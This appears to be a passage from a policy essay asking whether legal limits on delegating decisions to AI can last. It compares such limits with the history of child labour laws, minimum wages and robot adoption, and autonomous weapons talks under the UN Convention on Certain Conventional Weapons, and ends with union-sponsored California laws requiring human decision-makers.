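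Marx took much of this from factory inspectors and official commissions, who had reason to report that regulation worked. He also compared conditions before and after each act, but did not compare them with conditions in similar trades that the law had left alone. He thought the sewing machine was already moving clothing work from homes to factories, and that the acts hastened the change.

One of his own examples shows that a law and a machine are not enough to end child labor. More than 2,000 boys still swept British chimneys despite legislation and plenty of machines that could have done the job. An unenforced ban doesn't raise the price of the banned labor, so owners have no new reason to buy the machine.

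### How much the machines had already done

Nardinelli (1980), in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, gave technology a larger role than Marx did. He argued that child labor in textile mills was already declining before 1833, when Parliament passed the first effective act. Part of his evidence is the shift from water to steam power. Around 1835, children's share of the workforce was 50% to 200% higher in water-powered mills than in steam-powered ones. Even at the low end of that range, children were about 21% of workers in water mills and 14% in steam mills, so the spread of steam would have reduced child labor without any law. Cafe Hayek (2023), an economics blog, quotes his conclusion that the Factory Acts "did not cause the long-term decline in child labor." He credited new technology and rising family incomes.

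Some of the gap between water and steam mills may reflect location rather than machinery, because water mills often stood in remote valleys where owners struggled to find adult workers. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor* (Galbi, 1994) agrees that the children's share fell before effective legislation, but offers another explanation. Early mills hired children because adults without factory experience were not much use there, and the supply of experienced adults grew with the industry.

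The official figures also fit the view that the law had some effect, but the fall in child labor they show is doubtful. Inspectors began to enforce the 1833 act only after the factory census of 1835, and their returns show the number of children under 13 in textile mills falling from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838. Marx questioned similar figures from later decades because the surgeons who certified children's ages often recorded them as older than they were.

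*Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) checks the official record against the books of two large cotton firms, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt mills in Derbyshire. It matches named child workers to the 1851 census and finds that the census missed about a third of them. Correcting for this, it estimates that textile mills still employed 58,000 children under 13 in 1851, slightly more than the official count for 1835. At the Strutt mills, children's share of the workforce rose from 17.9% in 1838 to 22% in 1841, then fell to 11.5% in 1844. The number of children there then held steady until about 1860.

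Both firms used advanced machinery, but it did not quickly push children out. At Quarry Bank, improved spinning frames broke fewer threads, and by 1851 no child under 13 worked in the rooms that housed them. But the mill was producing more cloth, and it still needed children's small hands to tend the machines used for winding, carding and another kind of spinning. The evidence from You and Tertzakian covers only two firms, which were better able than small mills to pay for the schooling that the law required. It also does not cover the years before 1838, so it cannot directly test Nardinelli's claim about the earlier decline.

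If Nardinelli is right, the law mostly forbade what employers were already giving up, so the child labor precedent is weak evidence about whether rules can hold back a technology that firms want. If You and Tertzakian are right, employers wanted child workers for decades after the first acts, and the rules that finally kept children out had more resistance to overcome. Even Nardinelli finds that child employment in textiles rose again after 1860, until compulsory schooling halted the rise in the 1880s. Machines may also have helped the bans to pass. In the model in Doepke and Zilibotti's *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (2003), political support for bans grows as technology removes children's tasks.

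Nardinelli notes that Parliament also exempted the silk industry from most of the act's child labor provisions. Silk had the largest proportion of children of any textile industry, so the early law was weakest in the industry where doing without children would have been hardest.

### Minimum wages and robots

Modern minimum wages allow a better test of the mechanism, because they change at known dates and differ between neighboring places. In *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots*, Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026) used American census records and customs data for 1992 to 2021 to see when manufacturers first imported industrial robots. They compared similar firms on opposite sides of state borders, which had similar local economies but different minimum wages. A 10% higher minimum wage raised the likelihood of adopting robots by roughly 8% relative to the average rate, so about 108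 firms would buy robots where 100 otherwise would have.

The response is real but modest. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs* that the work is not yet peer reviewed and does not measure what happened to the workers. He also reports that studies of Turkey, China and Germany found similar effects, and that the German response was concentrated in plants with many manual workers doing routine tasks. Robert Seamans, one of Brynjolfsson's co-authors, says in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the results do not imply minimum wages are inherently harmful.

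*People versus machines* (Lordan and Neumark, 2018) used American survey data for 1980 to 2015 and classed an occupation as automatable if it ranked in the top third for routine tasks relative to manual and abstract ones. Among workers with no more than a high school education, a 10% rise in the minimum wage cut the share of jobs that were automatable by about 1%, which would lower it from its average of 30% to about 29.7%. The effect was nearly twice as large in manufacturing. The data cannot show that a machine took over each lost job, because an employer facing higher wages could also cut staff or move the work elsewhere.

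*Minimum Wages, Wages, and Price Pass-Through* (Ashenfelter and Jurajda, 2022) uses wages and Big Mac prices from almost all American McDonald's restaurants for 2016 to 2020. Higher minimum wages did not lead to faster adoption of touch-screen ordering, and the restaurants passed nearly all of the extra cost on to customers. A likely reason is that restaurants compete with others nearby that face the same wage law. A manufacturer whose rivals produce in another state or country can't raise prices as easily, so it has a stronger reason to mechanize.

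Together these studies support the direction of Marx's argument, but they do not show that every labor standard leads employers to adopt machines. Even the largest estimate is far too small to suggest that a minimum wage alone could transform an industry.

### One falling price, two opposite temptations

The same improvement in technology can reduce the pressure on one rule and increase it on another. Suppose an adult does a task for $10 and a child does it for $4. A machine does it for $16 now, and its price halves every year. Under a ban on child labor, the employer uses the adult or the machine, whichever is cheaper, and would save the difference between that price and $4 by hiring a child.

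Now suppose the law reserves a decision for people, such as whether to pay an insurance claim. A person makes the decision for $10, and the price of an AI decision follows the same path as the machine's price. By breaking the rule, the firm would gain $10 minus the AI price on each decision.

| Year | Price of the machine or AI | Gain from hiring a child illegally | Gain from delegating illegally |
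|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $16.00 | $6.00 | $0 |
| 1 | $8.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| 2 | $4.00 | $0 | $6.00 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $0 | $8.00 |
| 4 | $1.00 | $0 | $9.00 |
| 5 | $0.50 | $0 | $9.50 |

An expected penalty of $5 per task would be too small to stop child labor in the first year but large enough from the second year on, without any change in the law. The same penalty would enforce the limit on delegation for two years and then be too small. The yearly halving of the price is an assumption, and a slower fall would delay these changes but not reverse them.

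As long as AI decides only as well as a person, however, breaking the rule can never gain a firm more than $10 per decision. An expected penalty slightly above $10 per decision would therefore deter firms however cheap AI became. The penalty would have to grow with the number of decisions, because a firm that illegally delegated a million of them in year 5 would save $9.5 million, which might be much more than a fixed fine.

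The ceiling disappears if AI decides better than people do. Suppose an AI system spots fraud that the staff miss, and this is worth another $50 per claim. The firm would then gain $59.50 per claim by delegating in year 5, and the penalty would have to be about six times as large. Better AI decisions therefore threaten the rule more than cheaper ones do. They also weaken the case for the rule, since customers may prefer them.

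Labor standards raise the cost of employing people relative to using AI, so a government that improved conditions for claims staff would also have to enforce its limit on delegation more strictly to keep them in their jobs.

### When machinery strained labor standards

Better machines did not always make labor standards easier to keep. Marx observed that machinery first brought children into the mills by removing the need for muscular strength. Getting them out took later machines and much else.

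Limits on working hours faced pressure more like the pressure against limiting delegation, because owners of expensive machinery wanted to run it for as long as they could each day. Parliament limited hours anyway, and the limits lasted, so they are better evidence for a limit on delegation than the child labor ban is. But as machines improved, a longer day still raised output by roughly the same percentage, while the gain from delegating to AI grows as AI improves.

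Britain also restrained a machine directly. The Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone carrying a red flag to walk ahead of a self-propelled vehicle on the road, which removed most of the machine's speed advantage. This was a road safety rule, not a labor standard, but it resembles a requirement for human oversight more closely than anything in the Factory Acts. Parliament loosened it in 1878 and exempted light vehicles in 1896, when motor cars had become practical and their supporters were campaigning for change. Dropping the rule was sensible, and one episode proves little, but it shows how a requirement to keep a person beside a machine can be abandoned once the machine is good enough.

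### Tools that help people decide

A limit on delegation can also encourage innovation. If the law requires a person to decide, firms will pay for tools that help people decide faster, much as the pottery owners paid for better stoves. Suppose the $10 decision takes a claims handler ten minutes, and an AI tool that gathers the documents and drafts the reasons cuts this to three. The lawful decision now costs $3 plus the price of the AI. A firm that delegates the whole decision still pays for the AI, so it saves only $3 by breaking the law. This makes the limit much easier to enforce, even though AI has improved.

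This outcome depends on what the rule counts as a human decision. A tool that reduced the handler's part to ten seconds would save even more money, but nobody can judge a claim in ten seconds, so the oversight would be nominal. A law that required only a signature would favor that tool most. To encourage tools that help handlers judge claims, the law would have to set a standard for the review itself, such as requiring reviewers to catch errors that an inspector had planted in the files.

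No one has shown that any AI rule has steered innovation in this way. The minimum wage studies concern the price of labor, and none examines a law that requires a person to make a decision. The argument rests on economic reasoning and on cases like the potteries, where manufacturers could buy any machine that let them comply.

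## Military rivalry

Military rivalry makes a limit on delegation harder to maintain than commercial rivalry does, because an army that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose a war rather than customers. A common rule is also harder to enforce between governments, since nobody can reliably fine them as they can fine firms. Military rivalry had a mixed effect on labor standards, because armies needed healthy young men and generals sometimes had a reason to want children out of the factories.

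### Recruits as a reason for labor standards

Prussia is the usual example. In 1828 General Heinrich Wilhelm von Horn reported to the king that the factory districts of the Rhineland could not fill their quota of recruits, and he blamed children's night work. The king told his ministers to look for remedies. In 1839 Prussia barred children under nine from regular factory work, limited those under 16 to ten hours a day and banned them from night work.

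The law came eleven years after Horn's report, and historians have doubted that one led to the other. Altenstein, the education minister, had been asking provincial officials about factory children since 1824, largely because they were missing school. The law also made some schooling a condition of factory work, which fits his concerns better than Horn's. In *Ideas in Action* (2013), the sociologist Elisabeth Anderson traces the drafting and argues that earlier explanations neglected what the main reformers wanted. Prussia also appointed no factory inspectors until 1853, which would be surprising if the government thought its army depended on the law. Horn's report probably gave the reformers an argument that the king would listen to, but it did not cause the law by itself.

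Britain had a similar scare after the Boer War of 1899–1902. Major General Sir Frederick Maurice claimed that of every five men who wanted to enlist, only two were still effective soldiers two years later. The government appointed a committee on "physical deterioration," which reported in 1904 that it had no proof of a general decline. Volunteers came disproportionately from the poorest families, so their health was a poor guide to the health of the whole population. The alarm helped bring in school meals in 1906 and medical inspection of schoolchildren in 1907, but it did little for factory law.

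The military motive for labor standards was real but weaker than commonly claimed. It still favored the reformers, since generals worried about recruits could support the same laws as ministers worried about schooling.

### What happened to the rules in wartime

Once a war began, military need worked against labor standards. Protecting a child might give the army a better soldier in ten years, but the army needed shells that month. Britain's Factory and Workshop Act of 1901 let the Home Secretary exempt factories working for the Crown in a public emergency, and from August 1914 he used this power to lift limits on hours in munitions factories. Women and teenagers worked nights there, and many men worked the very long weeks that Pencavel studied. Germany passed a law permitting similar exemptions on August 4, 1914, the day Britain declared war on it. In 1917 H. A. L. Fisher, the British education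 minister, told Parliament that some 600,000 children had left school early to work during three years of war.

British officials later partly reversed course because the longest weeks added little output. After the war, the rules returned and in some respects became stricter. The Education Act of 1918 provided for a school-leaving age of 14 without exemptions and ended the half-time system. The 48-hour week followed in 1919.

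Labor standards therefore survived military rivalry by giving way to it for four years. Limits on delegation could survive in the same way if governments suspended them only during a war. But armies decide in peacetime which weapons to build and how to train their crews. A state that fears a rival's autonomous weapons can't wait for a war to develop its own, so it might suspend the limits with no end date.

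### Why removing the human decision can help

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A person switches the weapon on but may not know what it will hit, or when and where. Many military drones fall outside this definition because a pilot chooses the target. Some autonomous weapons, such as landmines, contain no AI.

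Removing the human decision shortens reaction time. Suppose drones approach a position at 40 meters a second and the defenders detect them at 800 meters, 20 seconds away. If a person takes six seconds to check and approve each shot, the defenders can stop at most three drones before the rest arrive. A system that needs two seconds per shot and no approval could stop ten. Navies accepted this reasoning for missile defense long ago. The American Phalanx gun, which entered service on ships in 1980, can find and fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew puts it in automatic mode.

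Delegating to AI also helps when the enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot, because a drone that can't receive commands usually misses unless software can finish the attack. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian news report that draws on the Guardian, describes drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine with a "last-mile" capability, meaning that AI takes over on the final approach. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At 15%, an army needs nearly seven drones for each expected hit, and at 75% fewer than two.

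Bondar's estimate, however, compares ways of steering a drone, not ways of choosing its target. In a last-mile attack, a pilot may already have chosen the vehicle that the software then follows. A person still makes the decision to strike, but can no longer reverse it. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable, which carries the signal without radio, so the pilot keeps control despite jamming. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but it is the military equivalent of the pottery owners' new stoves because it lets people keep deciding, with tolerable drawbacks.

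Software also lets one person operate more weapons. Suppose each attack takes a 20-minute flight, and the operator needs the last minute to choose the target and approve the strike. An operator who flies each drone by hand manages three attacks an hour. If software flies the first 19 minutes and the drones arrive one after another, the same operator can approve 60 an hour. Delegating the last minute too would allow more attacks only if the army had over 60 drones an hour for each operator. In this example, the army can leave the decision to strike with a person and still get nearly all the benefit of delegation.

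By Amdahl's law, that could change as drones become cheaper and more numerous. For now, Ukrainian practice seems close to the example. According to *Россия не сняла возражений*, a report from the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Украина, operators increasingly give tasks to a group of drones instead of piloting each one. Manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but expect people to keep deciding what to strike.

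### How much people still decide

It is harder to establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, notes that public information does not always show this. A video of a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether a pilot or software chose the truck. Armies and arms makers may exaggerate autonomy to impress enemies and buyers, or play it down to avoid blame.

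Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on June 1, 2025, using drones launched from trucks deep inside Russia, shows how people and AI can share control of an attack. President Zelensky said that Ukraine used 117 drones and as many operators. The Ukrainian security service said that some drones lost their signal and continued under AI control along a preplanned route. Even on this account, people had chosen the airfields and the type of target before launch.

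Observers disagree about how common fully autonomous attacks are. The ICRC says autonomous weapons are already in use and spreading. Activists say armies in some conflicts have sent out armed drones that can strike independently, but the Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), adds that such weapons have not been widely used. Both claims can be true, and they partly depend on whether a last-mile drone counts as choosing its own target.

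Human approval can also become a formality. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report that also relays the Guardian's reporting, says that Israel and the United States used AI-based targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran. That is one every 86 seconds on average. But this pace doesn't show how long people spent on each target, because many teams work at once and planners may have examined some targets weeks before. Judging the quality of the oversight would require records of who reviewed each target, how long they took and how often they rejected one, which armies rarely publish.

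### The Geneva conference

States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the treaty's group of government experts agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons in early September 2026. The agreement came after American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending a draft and removed its limit on delegation, a requirement for a person to check targets selected by AI before a strike, according to РБК-Украина.

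The following month, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for these weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The vote did not bind any state. The Assembly had adopted an earlier resolution on the same weapons, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), by 164 votes to 6 in December 2025, and that did not lead to a treaty either.

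The convention's members then met for their Seventh Review Conference, which opened on November 16, 2026, and ended early on November 21. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations on binding rules and finishing them within a year. Campaigners, including Human Rights Watch in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), also asked for a one-year mandate, to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The United States proposed a five-year process that would produce a non-binding document.

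Russia objected on the first day to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, join the debate, which stopped the conference from adopting an agenda. Campaigners suggested that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation stalled deliberately, while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept.

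The convention decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. According to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. РБК-Украина reports that South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement. Some delegates thought the laws of war, which already apply to these weapons, were enough.

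The compromise gives the government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could become a binding protocol or remain a set of guidelines. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused the word "negotiate," according to the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thoni, so the mandate refers to developing an instrument instead. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. She had some grounds for this, since the conference could easily have ended with no mandate.

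Under a consensus rule, the state least interested in a limit decides how strict the limit will be. The closest comparison in labor law is conventions between states, since each state chooses whether to join, but a state that stays out of a labor convention gains only some export orders. The possible loss is much larger with weapons, because a state that limits delegation while its rival delegates could lose a war. If that changes its payoff in the table from 0 to −20, delegating as well would leave it 22 better off. If it thought its rival was cheating, only an expected penalty above 22 would then keep it to the rule.

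States do not always vote as this calculation predicts. Ukraine is fighting a war in which last-mile drones matter a great deal, yet РБК-Украина lists it, along with China and Iran, among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. A state attacked with a weapon may want limits on it as much as the means to use it. However, being open to a protocol with unknown contents commits a state to little, and China abstained in October.

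### Weapons that states have given up

In 1995, members of the same convention, under the same consensus rule, adopted a protocol banning lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. They agreed on it before such weapons had come into general use, although the technology worked, American programs were well advanced, and a Chinese state company was offering a portable model for sale. The ban is the best evidence that rival powers sometimes renounce a useful weapon, and it shows that they can do so early.

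Armies gave up little by agreeing to the protocol on blinding lasers, however. They already had other ways to disable an enemy soldier, and they could keep the lasers they valued most, which measure distance and guide bombs. The protocol also does not cover blindness as a side effect of legitimate laser use. By contrast, engineers can add autonomy to drones, missiles, guns and submarines, and it may improve all of them, so a general ban would affect much of an arsenal.

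Bans on more useful weapons have proved less secure. Most states joined the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. They had kept to the ban for as long as they thought they would not need the weapon. Willing states made both this treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty outside the consensus rule, and supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty may do the same through the General Assembly. But a treaty without the main producers would leave most of the weapons untouched.

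The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Cordula Droege, one of its directors, said the treaty should above all prohibit machines that target people. The ban on unpredictable weapons looks easier to achieve, because commanders have their own reasons to avoid a weapon that may hit their troops. A ban on targeting people would constrain armies much more, since small drones commonly target soldiers on foot in Ukraine.

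Commanders may also prefer control to speed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and recommended more operator involvement. Such mistakes waste missiles and kill friendly troops, and a mistake against a nuclear power could start a larger war. To the extent that commanders want to avoid these mistakes, armies will keep people in charge without a treaty.

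Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, but even there governments resist a rule. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among those against. Yet the American, British and French governments had said in 2022 that they would keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their votes are better read as a refusal to let the Assembly direct their nuclear policy than as a wish to hand it to machines. The United States gave a similar reason for opposing another 2025 resolution, on military uses of AI. Reaching Critical Will's disarmament newsletter, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, quotes the American claim that settling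 the future of AI at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty."

An army's own caution about delegating to AI is useful, but it doesn't bind rival armies as a common rule would. It lasts only while the commander thinks human judgment is worth the delay, and better software or a desperate battle could change the commander's mind.

### A military exception to a civilian limit

Most delegation to AI is civilian, and an insurer that keeps people to handle claims does not weaken its country's army. A state could therefore exempt its armed forces and limit delegation everywhere else. The European Union's AI Act already exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

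By itself, a military exemption would remove little from a civilian limit. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put world military spending in 2024 at about 2.5% of global output. If a law reserved 10% of all work for people but exempted that 2.5%, the human share of the whole economy would fall only to about 9.8%. The danger is that the exemption could spread. Britain's exemptions in 1914 reached private factories with war contracts, and about three million people worked in munitions by the end of the war. Governments could now argue for exempting chip makers, power companies, shipping and cloud computing. If the exemption covered a fifth of the economy, the human share would fall to 8%, and the exempt firms would probably include those best able to delegate work to AI. The AI Act partly guards against this by exempting only systems used "exclusively" for purposes such as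 defense, so a system that both a defense ministry and a bank use must still meet the civilian rules.

Even a narrow exception leaves indirect pressure, since a richer country can afford more weapons. If a civilian limit lowered growth from 3% a year to 2%, the economy would be about 18% smaller after 20 years, and the country would have to spend about 3% of output on its military instead of 2.5% to keep the same budget. Many governments could manage that. If full delegation would have raised growth to 8% while the limit held it at 3%, the country would need to spend about 6.5%, and its generals would have a much stronger case against the limit. So whether civilian restraint is compatible with military rivalry depends largely on how much AI adds to growth, which nobody yet knows.

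A military exception could also affect how a state treats its citizens. Horn's complaint carried weight because the Prussian army needed recruits from the Rhineland. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that replaced most of its soldiers with machines would lose that reason to care about its citizens' health and loyalty, even if the law kept many people working in its offices. Many democracies have already replaced conscripts with smaller professional forces without taking away anyone's vote, so the effect may be weaker than they fear. But professional soldiers can still refuse to fire on a crowd, and an intent-aligned weapon would not.

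## Whether limits on delegation have an organized constituency

Firms and armies have strong reasons to resist limits on delegation to AI, so a limit will last only if it has a constituency, meaning a group with a shared stake in the rule and the means (votes, strikes, money, organization) to press for it and defend it. In the familiar account, the working class was the constituency for labor standards. It organized, won the vote and used both to pass factory laws. Limits on AI seem to have a weaker constituency, because the people who would benefit are scattered and most belong to no organization.

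This account is wrong about the first British laws but more accurate about later, more expensive ones. Limits on delegation also have more organized support than it suggests, though much of that support comes from people defending particular jobs. The harder problem is that delegation reduces the need for workers, which was the source of much of their power.

### Who could vote when Parliament passed the Factory Acts

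Britain extended the vote in four main steps before women gained it on equal terms in 1928. The shares of men in this table are rough figures for England and Wales.

| Reform | Who gained the vote | Men who could vote afterward | Main factory laws that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Middle-class men in towns | One in five | 1833, 1844, 1847, 1850 |
| 1867 | Many male workers in towns | One in three | 1874, 1878 |
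| 1884 | Many male workers outside towns | Three in five | 1891, 1901 |
| 1918 | Other men over 21, most women over 30 | Nearly all | 1937 |

Parliament passed the Factory Acts of 1833 to 1850 while about four in five men, and all the women and children the acts protected, had no vote. In 1842 the House of Commons refused to hear the Chartists, who had collected more than three million signatures for giving every man the vote. The same Parliament passed the Ten Hours Act five years later.

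Mill workers in Lancashire and Yorkshire organized even without votes. They formed short-time committees, which held meetings, collected evidence and sent delegates to London to ask for a ten-hour day. The cotton spinners' unions, whose best-known leader was John Doherty in Manchester, supplied money and experience. Spinners were skilled men who stood to gain a shorter day themselves. They relied on child assistants to mend broken threads, so if the law sent the children home after ten hours, the spinners would go home too.

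Their allies in Parliament were mostly evangelical Tories, who thought that long hours ruined children's health and kept them from religion and schooling. Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire land steward, began the public campaign in 1830 with a newspaper letter comparing the mill children to slaves. Michael Sadler introduced a ten-hour bill in the Commons, but in December 1832, at the first election after the vote was widened, he lost in Leeds to two Whigs, one from a family of flax spinners. Lord Ashley, later the Earl of Shaftesbury, took over. Many Tory landowners had nothing to lose from shorter hours in the mills, and some were angry with the mill owners for getting Parliament to repeal the tariffs on imported grain in 1846.

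But workers without votes had to take what Parliament offered. The short-time committees wanted a ten-hour day for everyone under 18 because it would have shortened the adults' day too. The 1833 act gave the youngest children a much shorter day than the teenagers, so owners could work two sets of children in turn and keep the adults at their machines. The ten-hour law did not pass until 1847. After many working men gained the vote in 1867, the cotton unions could press candidates directly, and a new Conservative government cut the textile week to 56.5 hours in 1874.

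A campaign for limits on delegation could therefore win its first laws without a mass movement of voters, if it had a determined core and allies with no stake in delegating. But the mills could not run without their workers, an advantage that people displaced by AI would lack.

### When workers support a ban

Not all workers wanted children out of the mills. Doepke and Zilibotti use a model to explain why workers' views differed and why they changed. Adults in the model are skilled or unskilled and have small or large families. Their children can go to school, which costs money, or do unskilled work. In the simulation, schooling raises a child's chance of becoming a skilled adult from 5% to 40%.

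A ban on child labor takes children out of the unskilled workforce. Unskilled labor becomes scarcer, so its wage rises, while skilled workers have fewer unskilled people to work with and their wage falls. Skilled adults therefore always oppose the ban in the model. Unskilled adults gain a higher wage but lose their children's earnings and have to pay for school. Counting only present income, an unskilled household gains if:

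*w′* − *pn* > *w*(1 + *nl*)

Here *w* is the unskilled wage without a ban, *w′* is the wage with one, *n* is the number of children, *l* is a child's output as a fraction of an adult's, and *p* is the cost of schooling per child. Doepke and Zilibotti set *l* at 0.1 and give each adult either one child or three. If schooling were free, the ban would need to raise the unskilled wage by more than 10% to benefit a family with one child and by more than 30% to benefit a family with three. A 20% rise would leave the small family about 9% better off and the large one about 8% worse off.

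In the model, parents choose the size of their family only once, so two lasting states are possible even if parents' values are the same in both. Without a ban, unskilled parents have many children, depend on the children's earnings and oppose one. With a ban, they have few children, would gain little from sending them to work, and want to keep the higher wage.

Technological change moves the model from one state to the other. As skilled work pays better, young parents begin to have fewer children and send them to school, even though child labor is still legal. Once enough families are small, a majority supports a ban. Support then keeps growing, because nobody has a reason to start a large family of child workers. Child labor in the model falls before the ban, which fits Nardinelli's evidence that it was already declining.

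There is some evidence that working-class support for child labor laws depended on how much families relied on their children's work. Doepke and Zilibotti cite the historian Hugh Cunningham's finding that in Lancashire the most persistent defenders of child labor were themselves working class, which embarrassed union leaders. In the mill villages of the American South, workers whose whole families worked in the mill tended to oppose the laws. In American states that restricted child labor by 1900, the birth rate fell from 35 to 26 between 1850 and 1900, but in states that waited until after 1910 it fell only from 31 to 30. The laws could also have caused this difference by leading parents to have fewer children.

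Doepke and Zilibotti's model fits the 1870s better than the 1830s. British families began to shrink only in the 1870s, and they say that humanitarian groups were a major force behind the first acts and that unions mattered more after mid-century. As a simplification, they assume that a majority of adults decides the law, and they argue that unions could influence Parliament by striking and campaigning even before their members could vote. The model also assumes that children compete with unskilled adults. But cotton spinners needed their child assistants, and backed a limit on children's hours because it would shorten their own.

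With AI, the counterpart of a child's wage is what a household gains from delegation. A claims handler would support a limit that raised her pay by 10%, even if her household lost the 3% of its income that cheaper services would have saved. A freelance designer who earns a third of her income from work that AI agents do for her would oppose a similar limit in her own trade. Her position is close to that of a parent with three children working in the mill.

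Timing could matter as much as it does in the model. If the limit comes first, people train for the reserved jobs, take out mortgages based on the salaries, and defend the rule. A limit that comes after delegation has less support, because few people have trained for those jobs and other businesses have come to rely on the cheaper service. Technology helped the ban on child labor by making schooling more valuable, but better AI could make training for a reserved job less valuable and leave the limit with fewer supporters each year.

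### Turnout, unions and trade in 17 countries

Britain's early start makes it unusual. Huberman and Meissner's study covers 17 countries between 1881 and 1913 and five laws: factory inspection, a minimum working age of 12, a ban on night work for women, an eleven-hour limit on women's workdays and compensation for accidents. For each year, they paired each country with every other one and recorded whether the first adopted a law that the second already had. They then tested whether adoption was more likely when the two countries traded more, and when the first was richer, had more of its people voting or had more of its workers in unions.

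Trade was the most reliable predictor. Voter turnout made a clear difference in the Americas and Australia but not in Europe. Austria, with no recorded turnout, had all five laws by 1895, while Canada, with turnout of about 61%, had no limits on women's hours until 1910. Countries with stronger unions were slightly less likely to copy a law, but this is poor evidence that unions slowed reform, because unions were strongest in the Americas and Australia, where governments felt little pressure from trading partners.

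Those results combine cheap laws with expensive ones, and the pattern changed when Huberman and Meissner separated the two. Trade, but not turnout, predicted the adoption of factory inspection and accident compensation, which cost employers little. Turnout and national income, but not trade, predicted the adoption of limits on women's and children's work, which cost more. By a rough calculation from their rounded figures, a country with 60% turnout was about 1.8 percentage points more likely than one with no voters to copy a partner's expensive law in a given year, when the average chance was about 3%.

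So voters helped most in passing expensive laws. The study measures when governments passed laws, not how well they enforced them, and turnout may stand in for other features of democratic countries, such as a free press. Still, the distinction between cheap and expensive laws applies directly to AI. Governments might copy a cheap limit from each other, such as a ban on AI parole decisions, without much public pressure, but the labor record suggests that requiring a minimum human share of the work would need voters' support.

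Pressure for the cheaper laws sometimes came from abroad. In 1904 France agreed to give Italian migrants the same benefits as French workers and removed some duties on Italian goods, and in return Italy agreed to raise its labor standards. Few Italians could vote, and Huberman and Meissner say the Italian government used the French demands to get around opponents at home. A country that limited delegation would have the same reason to want its trading partners to do so, because their firms would otherwise undercut its own.

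### Unions and the California laws

Unions are the best-organized supporters of limits on delegation in the United States. In April 2026 Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions with nearly 15 million members, presented a survey in which 95% of the workers surveyed said that a person should make decisions on hiring, firing and pay. The sample was more than 1,200, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). A month later the federation released polling it had conducted with David Binder Research, according to The Stand's *Polling shows massive support for workers-first AI protections* (2026). That sample was 1,588, according to Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA*.

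The AFL-CIO commissioned this research and campaigns for the policies it asked about, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Respondents also gave up nothing by agreeing. The question was about decisions concerning workers, and someone who wants a human boss may be happy for AI to settle insurance claims.

California's unions have turned some of this support into law. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill that forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire someone. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists it among several laws that unions sponsored that month, including these:

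| What the law requires | Union sponsor |
|---|---|
| No discipline or firing by AI alone | State labor federation and Teamsters |
| Licensed health professionals make clinical decisions | Nurses |
| AI may not replace California State University faculty | University faculty |
| Public school employees must be people | Teachers |
| Customers can reach a human representative within 15 minutes | Communications workers |

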